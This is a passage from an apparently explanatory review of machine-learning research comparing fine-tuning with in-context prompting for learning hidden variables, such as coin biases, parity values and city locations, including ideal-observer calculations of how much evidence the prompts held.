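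The other tasks use the same idea. The model has to predict the output of a program that contains an irrelevant function, say whether two cities are connected when a short route is enough to answer the question, or evaluate a true-or-false expression in which one part determines the result.

The researchers tested seven models with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They either fine-tuned each model on 1,600 examples or put up to 32 examples in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the fine-tuned score first.

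| Model | Sums | Code | Connections | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 88.4 / 50.1 | 2.0 / 32.2 | 48.5 / 60.1 | 51.7 / 65.3 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 46.6 / 55.6 | 17.7 / 44.5 | 34.7 / 37.4 | 53.7 / 54.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 45.4 / 53.7 | 46.5 / 53.1 | 31.3 / 44.4 | 63.7 / 68.5 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 89.9 / 63.4 | 53.7 / 58.2 | 21.3 / 35.6 | 66.3 / 68.1 |
| Yi-6B | 88.2 / 48.2 | 78.7 / 80.9 | 52.5 / 98.0 | 64.1 / 68.3 |
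| Qwen1.5-7B | 89.3 / 67.9 | 72.0 / 86.8 | 78.8 / 98.0 | 41.7 / 79.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.2 / 76.3 | 72.0 / 82.8 | 72.5 / 90.9 | 54.5 / 74.3 |

Prompting did better than fine-tuning in 24 of the 28 comparisons. The four exceptions were all on sums, for the three Qwen models and Yi-6B. Fine-tuning led by 21 to 40 points in those four, with the largest lead for Yi-6B, according to Yin and colleagues' figures, although they describe its advantage as slight and limited to Qwen.

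Some of the fine-tuned scores are suspiciously low. Qwen1.5-7B answered 71.9% of the true-or-false questions correctly before fine-tuning and 41.7% afterwards, which is worse than chance. On code, Qwen1.5-0.5B fell from 16.6% to 2.0%. These drops suggest that training had gone wrong, so they are weak evidence of how well fine-tuning can find a pattern. However, adding examples to the prompt could also lower scores. Qwen1.5-7B scored 78.0% on sums without examples and 67.9% with them.

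Accuracy on these tasks is also an indirect measure of whether a model has found the shortcut, because a model could get the right answer by doing the whole calculation. Yin and colleagues ran a further test in which the examples had the shortcut but the test questions didn't. Prompted models did better than fine-tuned ones, which the researchers count in favour of prompting. This advantage is useful in practice, but a model that had never noticed the shortcut and always did the whole calculation would also pass the test.

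### Disputes over fine-tuning settings

Ghosh and colleagues object that Yin and colleagues trained for only one epoch (a single pass through the examples). Ghosh and colleagues trained for up to 50 epochs and kept the best one. The median best epoch was between 7 and 8 for Llama 2 models and 37 for Llama 3 models, so stopping after the first could make fine-tuning look much worse than it is.

Yin and colleagues considered whether more training would help, and reported that Qwen1.5-1.8B stopped improving after about 100 training steps, roughly halfway through. But their procedure made progressively smaller changes to the weights, which would cause some levelling off anyway. The levelling off therefore doesn't show what a second or tenth epoch would have done.

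Ghosh and colleagues used their artificial language instead of rerunning the four tasks. They tested whether a model assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings with one small error. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning did better than prompting for most models, although prompting came close for a few, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. On altered versions of the grammar, fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods worked well only on the version with the smallest change.

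In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on 23 varied reasoning tasks. They tuned the settings more carefully, choosing the number of epochs and the training step size separately for each task. Two of the researchers, Jörg Bornschein and Razvan Pascanu, had also worked on the Gemini experiments with Lampinen. With 30 examples, Gemma 2 9B averaged 57.1% when prompted and 52.8% when fine-tuned. With about 150 examples, the fine-tuned model reached 69.7% and the prompted one stayed at 56.6%. Using the same settings for every task lowered the fine-tuned score to 60.2%, which removed most of its lead over prompting.

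Fine-tuning far outperformed prompting on one task with a hidden rule, in which the model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and labels each digit "Even" or "Odd" according to the running total. Gemma 2 27B got every string right after fine-tuning on about 100 examples, but fewer than 2% right when prompted with 300. This resembles GPT-3.5's failure on Parity Learning, with a newer model and far fewer training examples.

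The choice of training settings can't easily explain the reversal results. Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned for 100,000 steps and still saw almost no generalisation. Chaudhry and colleagues stopped training when performance on held-out data was best, and the model still failed. The evidence that prompting generalises better is therefore strong for reversals but much weaker for hidden patterns.

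### Do the two views contradict each other?

In *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuning beat prompting. This looks like the opposite of Lampinen and colleagues' result, but the experiments differed in what the data contained, what was new to the model and what the test required.

| Experiments | Data | New to the model | Test | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Connecting the Dots* | implies the answer | a label for a familiar city or rule | state or use the hidden value | fine-tuning |
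| Lampinen and colleagues, invented facts | states the facts | links between invented things | draw conclusions | prompting |
| Yin and colleagues | implies a shortcut | where the shortcut applies | solve similar problems | prompting, in 24 of 28 cases |
| Ghosh and colleagues | implies a grammar | the grammar | recognise new strings | fine-tuning, or neither if the grammar changes |
| Bornschein and colleagues | shows solved problems | varies by task | solve similar problems | prompting with 30 examples, fine-tuning with 150 |

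The difference between stated and implied facts probably matters most. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris helps a model predict every distance in the training data, so training rewards the model for working this out. Knowing the reverse of "Plato taught Aristotle" doesn't help a model predict that sentence. Training can therefore fail at reversals and still find hidden variables, and *Latent learning* describes combining many experiences as one of training's strengths.

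It also helps if the answer is something the model already knows, as with Paris. Pretraining offers no such help with a fictional director.

Lampinen and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in a small experiment with a made-up operation on mathematical expressions. It turned 64^x into x^64, for example, and "sin" into "meep". They wanted a procedure that a model couldn't learn just by matching it to one it already knew, as it could in *Connecting the Dots*. The examples implied the rules without stating them, and the test combined familiar types of expression in new ways. Prompting did better with few examples, but fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew, while prompting stayed about the same. The result is preliminary, but prompting may work better when a hidden rule is unfamiliar and examples are scarce.

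The tests differ too. Of the five studies in the table, only *Connecting the Dots* asked models to state a hidden variable. Yin and colleagues asked only for more answers of the kind already in the examples. Their results conflict with the idea that training is generally better at picking up implied patterns, but they conflict less with the finding that a fine-tuned model can name a hidden city, because the models in their study did not have to name anything.

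### Inverting a function despite the reversal curse

One result in *Connecting the Dots* seems to contradict the reversal curse. The training pairs always had x in the question and f(x) in the answer, but the models could work backwards from an output to the input better than the baseline.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest two reasons why the reversal curse might not apply. First, the models were learning simple functions, whereas the celebrity experiments used arbitrary links between new things. Second, the models already knew from pretraining how to invert a function. A model that has learned "subtract 11" can add 11 to −30 and get −19, even if it never stored that pair in either direction. A model can't work out Daphne Barrington's name from the film in this way, because no rule connects the two.

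This explanation fits the findings of Coda-Forno and colleagues. Treutlein and colleagues trained their models only on the answers, so the models never had to predict x from f(x). If inversion depended on recalling a pair backwards, the models should have failed at it. Their success is therefore some evidence that they had learned the rule itself. However, the researchers offer their two reasons as a hypothesis and didn't test them separately.

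The fine-tuned models could also give the name assigned to a particular function, which is harder to explain. The names were random, so the link between name and function was as arbitrary as the link between a celebrity and a film, and knowing how to invert a function wouldn't help. If the question listed the possible names, a model could avoid the reversal by recalling what each named function does and choosing the one that matched. The two reasons wouldn't account for its success if it had to produce the name without a list.

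## The view that the two are different learners

Neither method has been consistently better. Fine-tuning did better at identifying hidden cities, while Lampinen and colleagues found prompting better on invented facts, and Yin and colleagues found it better on most hidden shortcuts. On a third view, these mixed results are normal because fine-tuning and prompting are two learning algorithms with different inductive biases, the assumptions a learner relies on when several rules fit the examples equally well.

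In one sense this view can't be wrong. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. The view becomes interesting only if someone can identify each learner's bias and show the effects of both on the same examples.

### Finding the angle of a line

Confavreux and colleagues tried this with pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud". On a square grid of all the pairs, a straight line separates the two labels, and the latent variable is the line's angle. At 0° only the second number matters, and at 90° only the first. At 45° the label depends on which number is larger. At 30° both numbers matter, but the rule has no familiar name.

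The researchers gave both methods the same examples in the same order, with equal numbers of each label. They repeated this with more and more examples, up to 200 of each label, and restarted fine-tuning from the original weights each time. They tested the model on all 10,000 possible pairs. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and repeated key experiments on other open models with up to 27 billion weights.

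Fine-tuning and prompting reached similar accuracy at a similar speed, but their mistakes differed. The researchers fitted a straight line to the model's answers to find the angle it was in effect using. The prompted model's angle was too large when the true angle was 30° and too small when it was 60°. Both errors were towards 45°, as if the model were partly comparing which number was larger. The researchers think this tendency probably comes from pretraining.

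The prompted model also tended to give a new pair the label of an example that shared one of its numbers. This helps at 0° and 90°, where one number determines the label. As the researchers expected, accuracy was higher at 0°, 45° and 90° than at the other angles they tried. Both tendencies remained to some extent even with 200 examples of each label.

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether the model has learned the right angle. If the true line runs through the middle of the grid at 30°, a model that only compared the two numbers would still label about 89% of the pairs correctly, because only about 11% of the grid lies between that line and the 45° line where the numbers are equal. Two learners can therefore have similar scores even if one has the hidden variable badly wrong. The researchers inferred the angle from the model's labels and didn't ask the model to state the rule, so the experiment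 has no equivalent of a reflection question.

Fine-tuned Llama also did better at 0°, 45° and 90°, though its bias towards 45° was weaker. Some overlap is expected because both methods start from the same pretrained weights.

The order of the examples could also make the prompted model answer wrongly. When Baz and Rud examples strictly alternated, it gave every new pair the next label in the alternation, even if the same pair appeared in the prompt with the other label. This happened in all ten runs, whereas longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. Alternation does predict the next label in the list, but it was not the pattern the researchers intended. Training on one example at a time should make this mistake less likely, because no two labels appear side by side. However, the researchers report the ordering test only for prompting.

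Several newer and larger models were less accurate than Llama 3 8B, but the same tendencies appeared in Qwen and Gemma models, especially with few examples. The tendencies were weaker in Llama when the researchers replaced the numbers with adjectives ranging from "Abysmal" to "Amazing".

The fine-tuned model was more confident in its answers at the same accuracy. The researchers looked for internal differences with representational similarity analysis, which measures how similar a network's internal responses are for each pair of inputs. The resulting table shows which differences between inputs produce large differences in the network's responses and which produce small ones, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014).

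By the middle layers of fine-tuned Llama, the responses had collapsed into two opposite groups, one for each label. The prompted model kept more of the differences between pairs with the same label. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this loss of detail may explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalise poorly, but they found only a correlation and leave testing for causation to future work.

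### Learning an artificial grammar

Ghosh and colleagues also gave both methods the same examples, but their latent variable is a whole grammar. The grammar builds strings of digits from rules that mostly offer two equally likely choices. One rule produces 3 1 or 1 2 3, another produces 6 5 or 6 4 5, and another produces 9 8 7 or 8 7. Higher-level rules set the order of these blocks. For example, the grammar can produce the fragment 6 5 8 7 3 1 but not 6 5 8 7 1 3. The model sees only finished strings, without instructions.

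The researchers argue that comparing the two methods' losses on correct strings would be misleading. The fine-tuned and prompted versions have different weights and different text in front of each string, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better knowledge of the grammar. Their test with slightly faulty strings avoids this problem. Its score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

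After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, all 18 models scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, average scores by model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers stopped at 32 so that the examples would fit in every model's context window. However, fine-tuning also scored higher when the number of examples was equal. In a separate test with up to 1,536 strings in the prompt, models with long context windows stopped improving before the window was full.

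The clearest sign of different biases came when the researchers kept the grammar but replaced the digits with letters, or with tokens that rarely occur in pretraining data. The scores of fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B changed fairly little, while the prompted model's scores varied more and were lowest with the rare tokens. Since the hidden structure was the same each time, the prompted model was evidently relying on what it had learned about the symbols in pretraining.

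Fine-tuning lost its advantage and only matched in-context learning when the researchers tested the same models on grammars with one to five altered rules, such as 1 3 2 in place of 1 2 3. This result is hard to interpret. Strings from an altered grammar are wrong under the original one, so there is little reason to expect a model that has learned the original to prefer them to strings with random errors.

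The two methods were also no longer equal on English text, where fine-tuning did better on a standard set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, even for unfamiliar genres of writing. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, had already found that fine-tuned models can generalise well to unfamiliar kinds of data. They used the same models and the same number of examples for both methods, which earlier comparisons had often not done.

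Ghosh and colleagues compared the biases directly by checking whether the fine-tuned and prompted versions of a model had high losses on the same strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The researchers conclude that the two methods behave similarly at first and diverge as the model learns more.

Another possible explanation is that the losses diverge only because the model learns more from fine-tuning than from prompting. Two perfect learners would give every string its true probability, so they would agree completely. Fine-tuning may come close to that point while prompting falls well short of it.

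### Istanbul instead of Ankara

In both studies the prompted model relied more heavily on pretraining. But training does not always free a model from its earlier expectations, since fine-tuned GPT-3.5 confused Ankara with Istanbul in *Connecting the Dots*.

The two cities are about 350 km apart, roughly as far as London is from Paris, and the researchers report that the model could tell those two apart. Proximity is therefore an unlikely cause. Noise in the distances is also unlikely, because the documents in the final version of the task compared each hidden city with 500 others, and averaging over that many measurements should place a city to within about 10 or 20 km. The researchers instead attribute the problem to a strong preference for well-known cities, left over from pretraining. The model also had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city.

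This bias made the model name the familiar city, whereas the pull towards 45° produced a compromise between the true answer and the familiar one. The model's weights may still have held some evidence for Ankara, much as models that favoured 0.8 for every biased coin still differed slightly according to the coin's true bias.

Because the researchers then used only famous cities, the published comparison covers only cases where the fine-tuned model's bias favoured the right kind of answer. Fine-tuning's advantage might have been much smaller with less famous cities. The researchers report no prompted version of the Ankara trial, so it is unclear whether a prompted model would have made the same mistake.

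### Can the view predict which method will win?

A good test of explanations based on bias is whether someone who knows the biases can predict which method will do better on a new task. Explaining a known result is a weaker test, because it is easy to say afterwards that prompting's assumptions did or didn't suit the task.

Confavreux and colleagues correctly predicted that prompting would do better at 0°, 45° and 90° than at other angles. But they were predicting which angles would be easy for a prompted model, not whether prompting would beat fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model also did better at those angles.

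The idea that prompting relies on pretraining seems to predict the wrong result for *Connecting the Dots*. Paris, Tokyo and New York are very familiar answers, so prompting should have worked well, but prompted GPT-3.5 failed. A defender of the view could reply that the model knew the cities but wasn't used to working out a location from distances. That may well be true, but people tend to come up with this sort of explanation only after seeing the result.

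Researchers also disagree about which method has which bias. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, tested for these biases roughly as follows. Red circles and red squares are "dax", blue squares are "wug", and the model has to label a blue circle. A learner that looks for a simple rule will decide that colour determines the label and answer "wug". A learner that goes by similarity has no clear answer, because a blue circle shares its shape with one dax and its colour with the wug.

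Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, followed the rule when they had learned the examples through training, but relied on similarity to the examples when these were in the prompt. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a 2024 study of human and machine learning, suggests nearly the opposite, that learning from context can be more rule-like than ordinary training. The study links its account to the structure of the task. A single network capable of both kinds of learning did better with similar examples grouped together when the task had a rule-like structure, and better with examples mixed together when it didn't.

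Differences in pretraining could explain some of the conflict. Chan and colleagues found that, with a version of the colour-and-shape test in its prompt, a language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule, while one with 1 billion went almost entirely by similarity. They also made a small transformer follow rules in its prompt by first training it on problems that required this. The bias therefore depends on the model and its training, as well as on whether the examples are in the prompt.

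More recent work supports this. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on prompts where copying a nearby example gives one answer and combining information from across the prompt gives another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer, and most of the others preferred the one reached by combining information.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used prompts whose examples had reversed labels, such as "negative" for a favourable film review. Models often switched between following the examples and relying on patterns memorised in pretraining. On film reviews, small models consistently relied on the memorised patterns, while large ones often followed the prompt.

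### What a predictive version would need

To predict a winner, researchers would need to know what each method favours before it has any examples, and how far each example shifts it. Bayesian statistics offers a simple way to write this down. Let z be the true value of the latent variable and r its strongest rival. After n examples,

log-odds of z over r = b + n × w × e

- b is the learner's starting preference, which is negative if it favours the rival.
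- e is the average evidence that one example provides for z over r.
- w is the share of that evidence the learner uses, so an ideal observer has w = 1.

If b is negative, the learner comes to favour z once n is greater than −b/(w × e). Suppose a model starts out favouring Istanbul over Ankara by 1,000 to 1, so that b is about −6.9, and each distance provides one unit of evidence. An ideal observer would need seven distances, and a learner with w = 0.01 would need about 690. (These numbers are invented, and real models may not add up evidence so neatly.)

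This allows one method to lead at first and the other to overtake it, as in Bornschein and colleagues' experiments, where prompting was ahead with 30 examples and fine-tuning with 150. It also separates the starting preference from w, which the word "bias" can confuse. Prompted GPT-3.5 barely improved between 10 and 200 examples in *Connecting the Dots*, so its main problem may have been a very small w, with its starting preference mattering much less.

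*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a usable forecast for prompting. It derives the expected error of a simplified transformer that must infer a linear relationship from examples in its prompt. Part of that error depends on how well the test tasks match the pretraining tasks.

They illustrate the idea with a simpler measure. In the easiest case, it divides the strength of each direction in the test tasks by its strength in pretraining and averages the results. Suppose the pretraining tasks have a strength of 1.5 in one direction and 0.5 in another. Test tasks with the same mixture score (1.5/1.5 + 0.5/0.5)/2 = 1. If all the test tasks lie in the stronger direction, with the same total strength of 2, the score is (2/1.5)/2, or about 0.67. If they all lie in the weaker direction, the score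 is (2/0.5)/2 = 2, which indicates a worse match.

The full measure also predicted how well more realistic transformers performed, though still only on linear relationships. Nobody has an equivalent figure for how well pretraining prepared a language model to locate a city from distances.

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) suggests a more general starting preference by showing that training a model to predict each item in a sequence from the earlier ones favours simple explanations that fit the data. This would help explain why a model might choose n − 11 over a contrived alternative. But using this preference to forecast a model's choice would require defining simplicity in advance, and what is simple for a model probably depends on what it has already learned.

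*Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) connects out-of-context reasoning in fine-tuned models to the implicit bias of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Many sets of weights can fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to reach some kinds more often than others. A forecast would also need to account for the training settings, because Gemma's ability to learn a hidden function depended heavily on which layers the researchers trained.

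The number-pair task would be a good test of such a forecast. Researchers could estimate b and w for both methods at a few angles, then publish predictions for other angles and models before running those experiments. They could also ask the models to state the rule, to check whether the same estimates predict success on reflection questions. A forecast that worked only for Llama 3 8B would still help someone decide how to teach that model, but it would be weak evidence for a general theory of prompting and training.

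## Whether the prompt held too little evidence

*Connecting the Dots* put at most 200 documents in a prompt, but fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on between 1,500 and 32,000 documents relevant to a given question. If 200 documents are too few to reveal the latent variable, we can learn little about in-context learning from the poor prompted scores. One way to check is to calculate how many documents an ideal observer, who uses all the evidence, would need, which is far fewer than 200 for most of the test questions.

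### Coins

The hardest of the coin questions is whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. After n tosses, the share of heads varies around the true bias with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/n), or 0.458/√n, for the 70% coin and √(0.8 × 0.2/n), or 0.4/√n, for the 80% coin. The observer picks a cutoff between 70% and 80% and answers "0.8" if the share of heads is above it.

For a normal distribution, 10% of outcomes lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. To be right 90% of the time with either coin, the observer therefore needs a cutoff 1.28 standard deviations above 0.7 and also 1.28 standard deviations below 0.8. Both are possible once

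0.1 = 1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4)/√n

which gives √n = 11 and n = 121. For 95% confidence, 1.645 replaces 1.28 and n comes to about 199. The exact calculation in *Connecting the Dots*, which uses the binomial distribution, gives 122 and 200.

The largest prompt held just enough tosses for an ideal observer to answer this question correctly 95% of the time. With 100 tosses, the observer would be right about 88% of the time, and with 10 tosses, about 65%.

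The other coin questions need much less evidence. Nine tosses are enough to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin favours heads or tails 70% of the time. Telling a 70% coin from a fair one takes about 40 tosses. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 failed at this question after training four times over on 1,500 tosses of each coin, though fine-tuned GPT-4 did very well. Having plenty of evidence doesn't guarantee that either method will succeed.

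### Parity

The eight variables in Parity Learning have 256 possible assignments of 0 and 1. Each document gives an equation modulo 2 (whether a sum is odd or even). An equation that doesn't follow from the earlier ones halves the remaining assignments, so eight independent equations leave only one.

At least one of the eight sums must contain an odd number of terms to distinguish an assignment from the one made by swapping every 0 and 1. The swap changes each term by one, so a sum of four or six terms changes by an even amount and stays odd or even as before. For example, if A and C are 1 and B and D are 0, then A + B + C + D equals 2 both before and after the swap. Adding A a second time makes the sum 3 before the swap and 2 after it, so a five-term sum can distinguish the two assignments. Knowing that four of the variables equal 1 wouldn't help, because the swapped assignment also has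 four ones.

The documents use sums of four, five or six terms about equally often, so roughly a third of them can rule out the swap. A random document contradicts any other wrong assignment more than a third of the time. The chances that each of the 255 wrong assignments survives add up to about one in a thousand after 20 documents and less than one in 10³² after 200.

Twenty of these sums would almost always be enough to identify the values, but GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 32,000 of them still gave the correct values an average probability of only 80%. Both methods therefore used the evidence very inefficiently.

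### Locations

A distance from one known city places the hidden city somewhere on a circle. A second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance or a compass direction usually shows which point is right.

The researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances, converted half of them to miles, and rounded them all to the nearest hundred. Together these steps give each distance an error with a standard deviation of about 120 km. Each distance limits the city's position only along the line towards the known city, so n distances in evenly spread directions provide about n/2 measurements for each of the map's two dimensions. The typical error in position is then about 240/√n km.

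About half the documents give distances and the rest give directions. A prompt of 10 documents should therefore be enough to locate the city to within about 110 km, and a prompt of 200 to within about 25 km. In the example multiple-choice question about Paris, the nearest wrong answer is Luxembourg, nearly 300 km away.

This assumes an observer who knows exactly where each city is. If GPT-3.5's imprecise knowledge of city locations adds an error of 300 km to each distance, 100 distances would still give a position within about 65 km, as long as those errors don't all point the same way.

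### What the calculations rule out

The table gives approximate requirements for an ideal observer. In Mixture of Functions, three input-output pairs are almost always enough to identify which of the five functions produced a document. The main risk is that all the documents come from the same function, which happens about 0.2% of the time with ten documents (2 × (1/2)¹⁰).

| What the observer must find | Documents needed |
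|---|---|
| Which way a 70% coin is biased, with 90% confidence | 9 |
| Whether the bias is 0.7 or 0.8, with 90% confidence | 122 |
| Whether the bias is 0.7 or 0.8, with 95% confidence | 200 |
| All eight parity variables, with 99.9% confidence | 20 |
| A city's position to within about 110 km | 10 |
| Both functions in a mixture, with 99.8% confidence | 10 |

So the information was mostly in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 failed to use it. This is especially clear for parity, where finding the values takes several steps, each depending on the last, and the model had to do them all without writing anything down.

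More examples might still have helped a learner that uses only a small share of the evidence in each one. The calculations show that 200 documents were enough in principle, but not whether GPT-3.5 could have succeeded with 5,000.

### Separating stored evidence from used evidence

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, provide a way to measure how much of the available evidence a model uses. They count the bits that a dataset saves in encoding the correct answer to a new question. If the data raise the probability of that answer from 0.25 to 0.5, they save one bit, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 saves another. On average,

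expected gain = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The formula applies to both fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning stores the data in the model's weights, while prompting stores them in the key–value cache, the internal record a model builds as it processes its prompt.

As a simple example with invented probabilities, suppose someone asks for the value of one variable in Parity Learning. Before seeing any data, the model gives a probability of 0.25 to "0", 0.25 to "1" and 0.5 to answers of the wrong type.

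- The bits stored are the information that the memory holds about this particular answer. A prompt with 200 sums settles the variable's value, so this term is one bit.
- Prior repair is the gain from correcting the model's general expectations about answers. Any set of examples shows that answers are always 0 or 1, which can raise the probability of each from 0.25 to 0.5 and save one bit. Chlon and Huang use this term to explain why examples with random labels can still improve a model's performance.
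- Decoding loss is the amount by which the model's prediction falls short of the best prediction that its memory would allow.

With no decoding loss, the model would gain two bits and assign the right answer a probability of 1. If it learns the format and then guesses, as prompted GPT-3.5 tended to do, it gains only one bit, so its decoding loss is one bit.

We can also estimate decoding loss without knowing how much information the prompt contains, by fine-tuning the model on the same documents. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning can extract more information about the answer than the documents hold, so both have the same maximum gain. If the documents fit in the context window, the cache keeps all of their information, and the prompted model falls short of that maximum only through decoding loss. The fine-tuned model's lead over the prompted model therefore can't exceed this loss.

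Suppose the fine-tuned model always gives the right value a probability of 0.8. It gains log₂(0.8/0.25), or about 1.7 bits, which is 0.7 bits more than the prompted model. The prompted model's decoding loss must then be at least 0.7 bits. The actual loss in this example is one bit, so the fine-tuned model's lead is only a lower bound on it.

The argument requires both methods to receive the same data, which they did not in *Connecting the Dots*. This hardly matters for parity, because 200 sums determine every variable and another 31,800 add almost nothing. But an observer choosing between coin biases of 0.7 and 0.8 after 200 tosses is wrong about 5% of the time, so further tosses could add up to about 0.3 bits. A fine-tuned model would have to lead by more than that to show any decoding loss in the prompted model.

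### Where the formula has been tested

Chlon and Huang tested the formula most thoroughly on a transformer with only 104,194 weights, which they had trained to infer linear relationships from examples. When all the examples fitted in the context window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model worse, and prompting beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits on a query of 16 new examples. Fine-tuning overtook prompting only when there were far too many examples for the window. With a window that held 8 examples, this happened at 128 examples.

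In theory, one method beats the other if its measured gain exceeds the most the other could possibly gain. This test predicted a winner in 25 of 64 comparisons on the small transformer and 36 of 96 on three other kinds of network: one for tables of data, one for 3D shapes and one for judging depth from photographs. The prediction was right every time.

The only language model in these comparisons was GPT-2, from 2019. With four passages of Shakespeare that fit in its context window, fine-tuning beat prompting by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so the prompted model's decoding loss was at least that large. Chlon and Huang attribute this gap to a lack of prior repair, meaning that the prompted model had not fully adjusted its general expectations to the new kind of text. This is different from failing to infer a hidden value. A large decoding loss therefore doesn't show which of the two failures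 caused it.

No model in these comparisons had to state a latent variable. The formula also concerns probabilities, and its conclusions don't always hold for accuracy. On a table of speech sounds, TabPFN, a model that reads labelled rows in its context, needed 0.61 bits per label, while XGBoost, a standard method trained on the same rows, needed 0.81, but XGBoost's labels were slightly more accurate.

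Even when two models have almost the same average probability, the score used in *Connecting the Dots*, they can need very different numbers of bits. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 needs about 0.3 bits per answer. One that gives it a probability of 1 four times out of five and 0.01 the fifth time needs 1.3 bits. The published averages are therefore not enough to calculate GPT-3.5's decoding loss.

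### A coin in the weights and a coin in the prompt

With coins, we can see more closely how each method uses evidence, because we can compare a model's estimate with the true bias. *Connecting the Dots* set the proportions of heads and tails in its fine-tuning data exactly, instead of tossing the coins at random. For a coin with a bias of 0.8, the more likely result appeared in four out of five documents.

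The models nevertheless overestimated how biased the coins were. On the training task, they gave heads an average probability of about 0.97 for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, and about 0.82 for one that landed heads 70% of the time. They were just as extreme for coins biased towards tails, but about right for fair coins.

This might explain why every model preferred 0.8 when given a choice between 0.7 and 0.8. If a model has learned a bias of 0.82, "0.8" is a fairly accurate report of it. Treutlein and colleagues checked this by scoring the models' answers against the biases they had learned, but the results were inconclusive. When the models wrote down a coin's probability, the new scoring raised GPT-4's score and lowered GPT-3.5's.

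The researchers don't know why the models overshot. They suggest that earlier training on human feedback may have made the models assign too much probability to the most likely answer, or that OpenAI's fine-tuning service may do something OpenAI doesn't disclose. Under either explanation, the overshoot was not caused by too little evidence in the prompt.

Prompted models make different errors. Gupta and colleagues found that when models started with skewed expectations, they always favoured heads. Three tosses in the prompt improved the models' estimates a lot, but even 100 didn't bring them fully into line with the coin. The researchers fitted the models' behaviour best by assuming that each new toss multiplied the weight of all earlier ones by a factor γ, which would be 1 for an ideal observer of an unchanging coin. The fitted values ranged from 0.31 for a small Gemma 2 model to 0.91 for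 a version of Mistral 7B.

A model whose memory of earlier tosses fades can learn only a limited amount from a prompt, however long it is. With a discount factor of γ, an endless series of tosses provides only as much evidence as (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) equally weighted ones, or about 21 tosses for γ = 0.91. That is plenty for telling which way a coin is biased, but even an ideal observer with 21 tosses could choose correctly between biases of 0.7 and 0.8 only about 70% of the time.

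This discount may not explain why GPT-3.5 gained so little between 10 and 200 examples. Gupta and colleagues studied small open models, and they illustrated the discount with a coin whose bias changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. Giving less weight to old tosses makes sense for a coin like that, and models might do it less when the bias stays the same. The discount also can't explain why prompted GPT-3.5 failed at the easier coin questions, unless the model discounted older examples very steeply.

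The tests by Samanta and colleagues make a shortage of evidence an even less likely explanation. Their prompts included running totals of heads and tails, so a model only had to turn the two totals into a probability to match the ideal answer. Even so, the models often undershot or overshot it.

The format of the tosses also mattered, mainly for small models. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had an average error of 26 percentage points when each toss came in a separate message, 15 points with ten tosses per message and 18 points with all 100 in a single message. *Connecting the Dots* used separate exchanges, which are equivalent to the worst of these formats. This makes it more plausible that a plain list would have raised GPT-3.5's scores.

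### Prompts with thousands of examples

Models with longer context windows can take far more than 200 examples, and on some tasks they keep improving as examples are added. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports gains beyond 2,000 examples with a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to read up to 80,000 tokens. Prompting came close to fine-tuning on thousands of examples from the same dataset, and sometimes beat it. One of the tasks was to sort questions into 50 categories.

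On a task like that, more examples could help simply because the prompt is more likely to contain one that resembles the new question. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, distinguish tasks a model can do by finding the most similar examples from tasks that require it to understand all the examples. Of the 12 models they tested, the best did well on the first kind with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, but many got much worse on the second kind at only 16,000.

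Coins and parity clearly belong to the second kind. No single toss resembles the answer to a question about a coin's bias, and a sum that contains a variable doesn't reveal the variable's value. Locations is similar, though an unusually informative document could help. The gains beyond 2,000 examples are therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5 would have found these latent variables with a longer prompt.

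Some results with hidden structure are much more encouraging. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, gave Qwen and Llama models sequences produced by a hidden Markov model, a process whose hidden state changes at random from step to step and affects which symbol appears. An example is a machine that occasionally switches between two settings, one that mostly prints A and one that mostly prints B. To predict the next letter well, an observer must judge which setting the machine is probably in and how often it switches.

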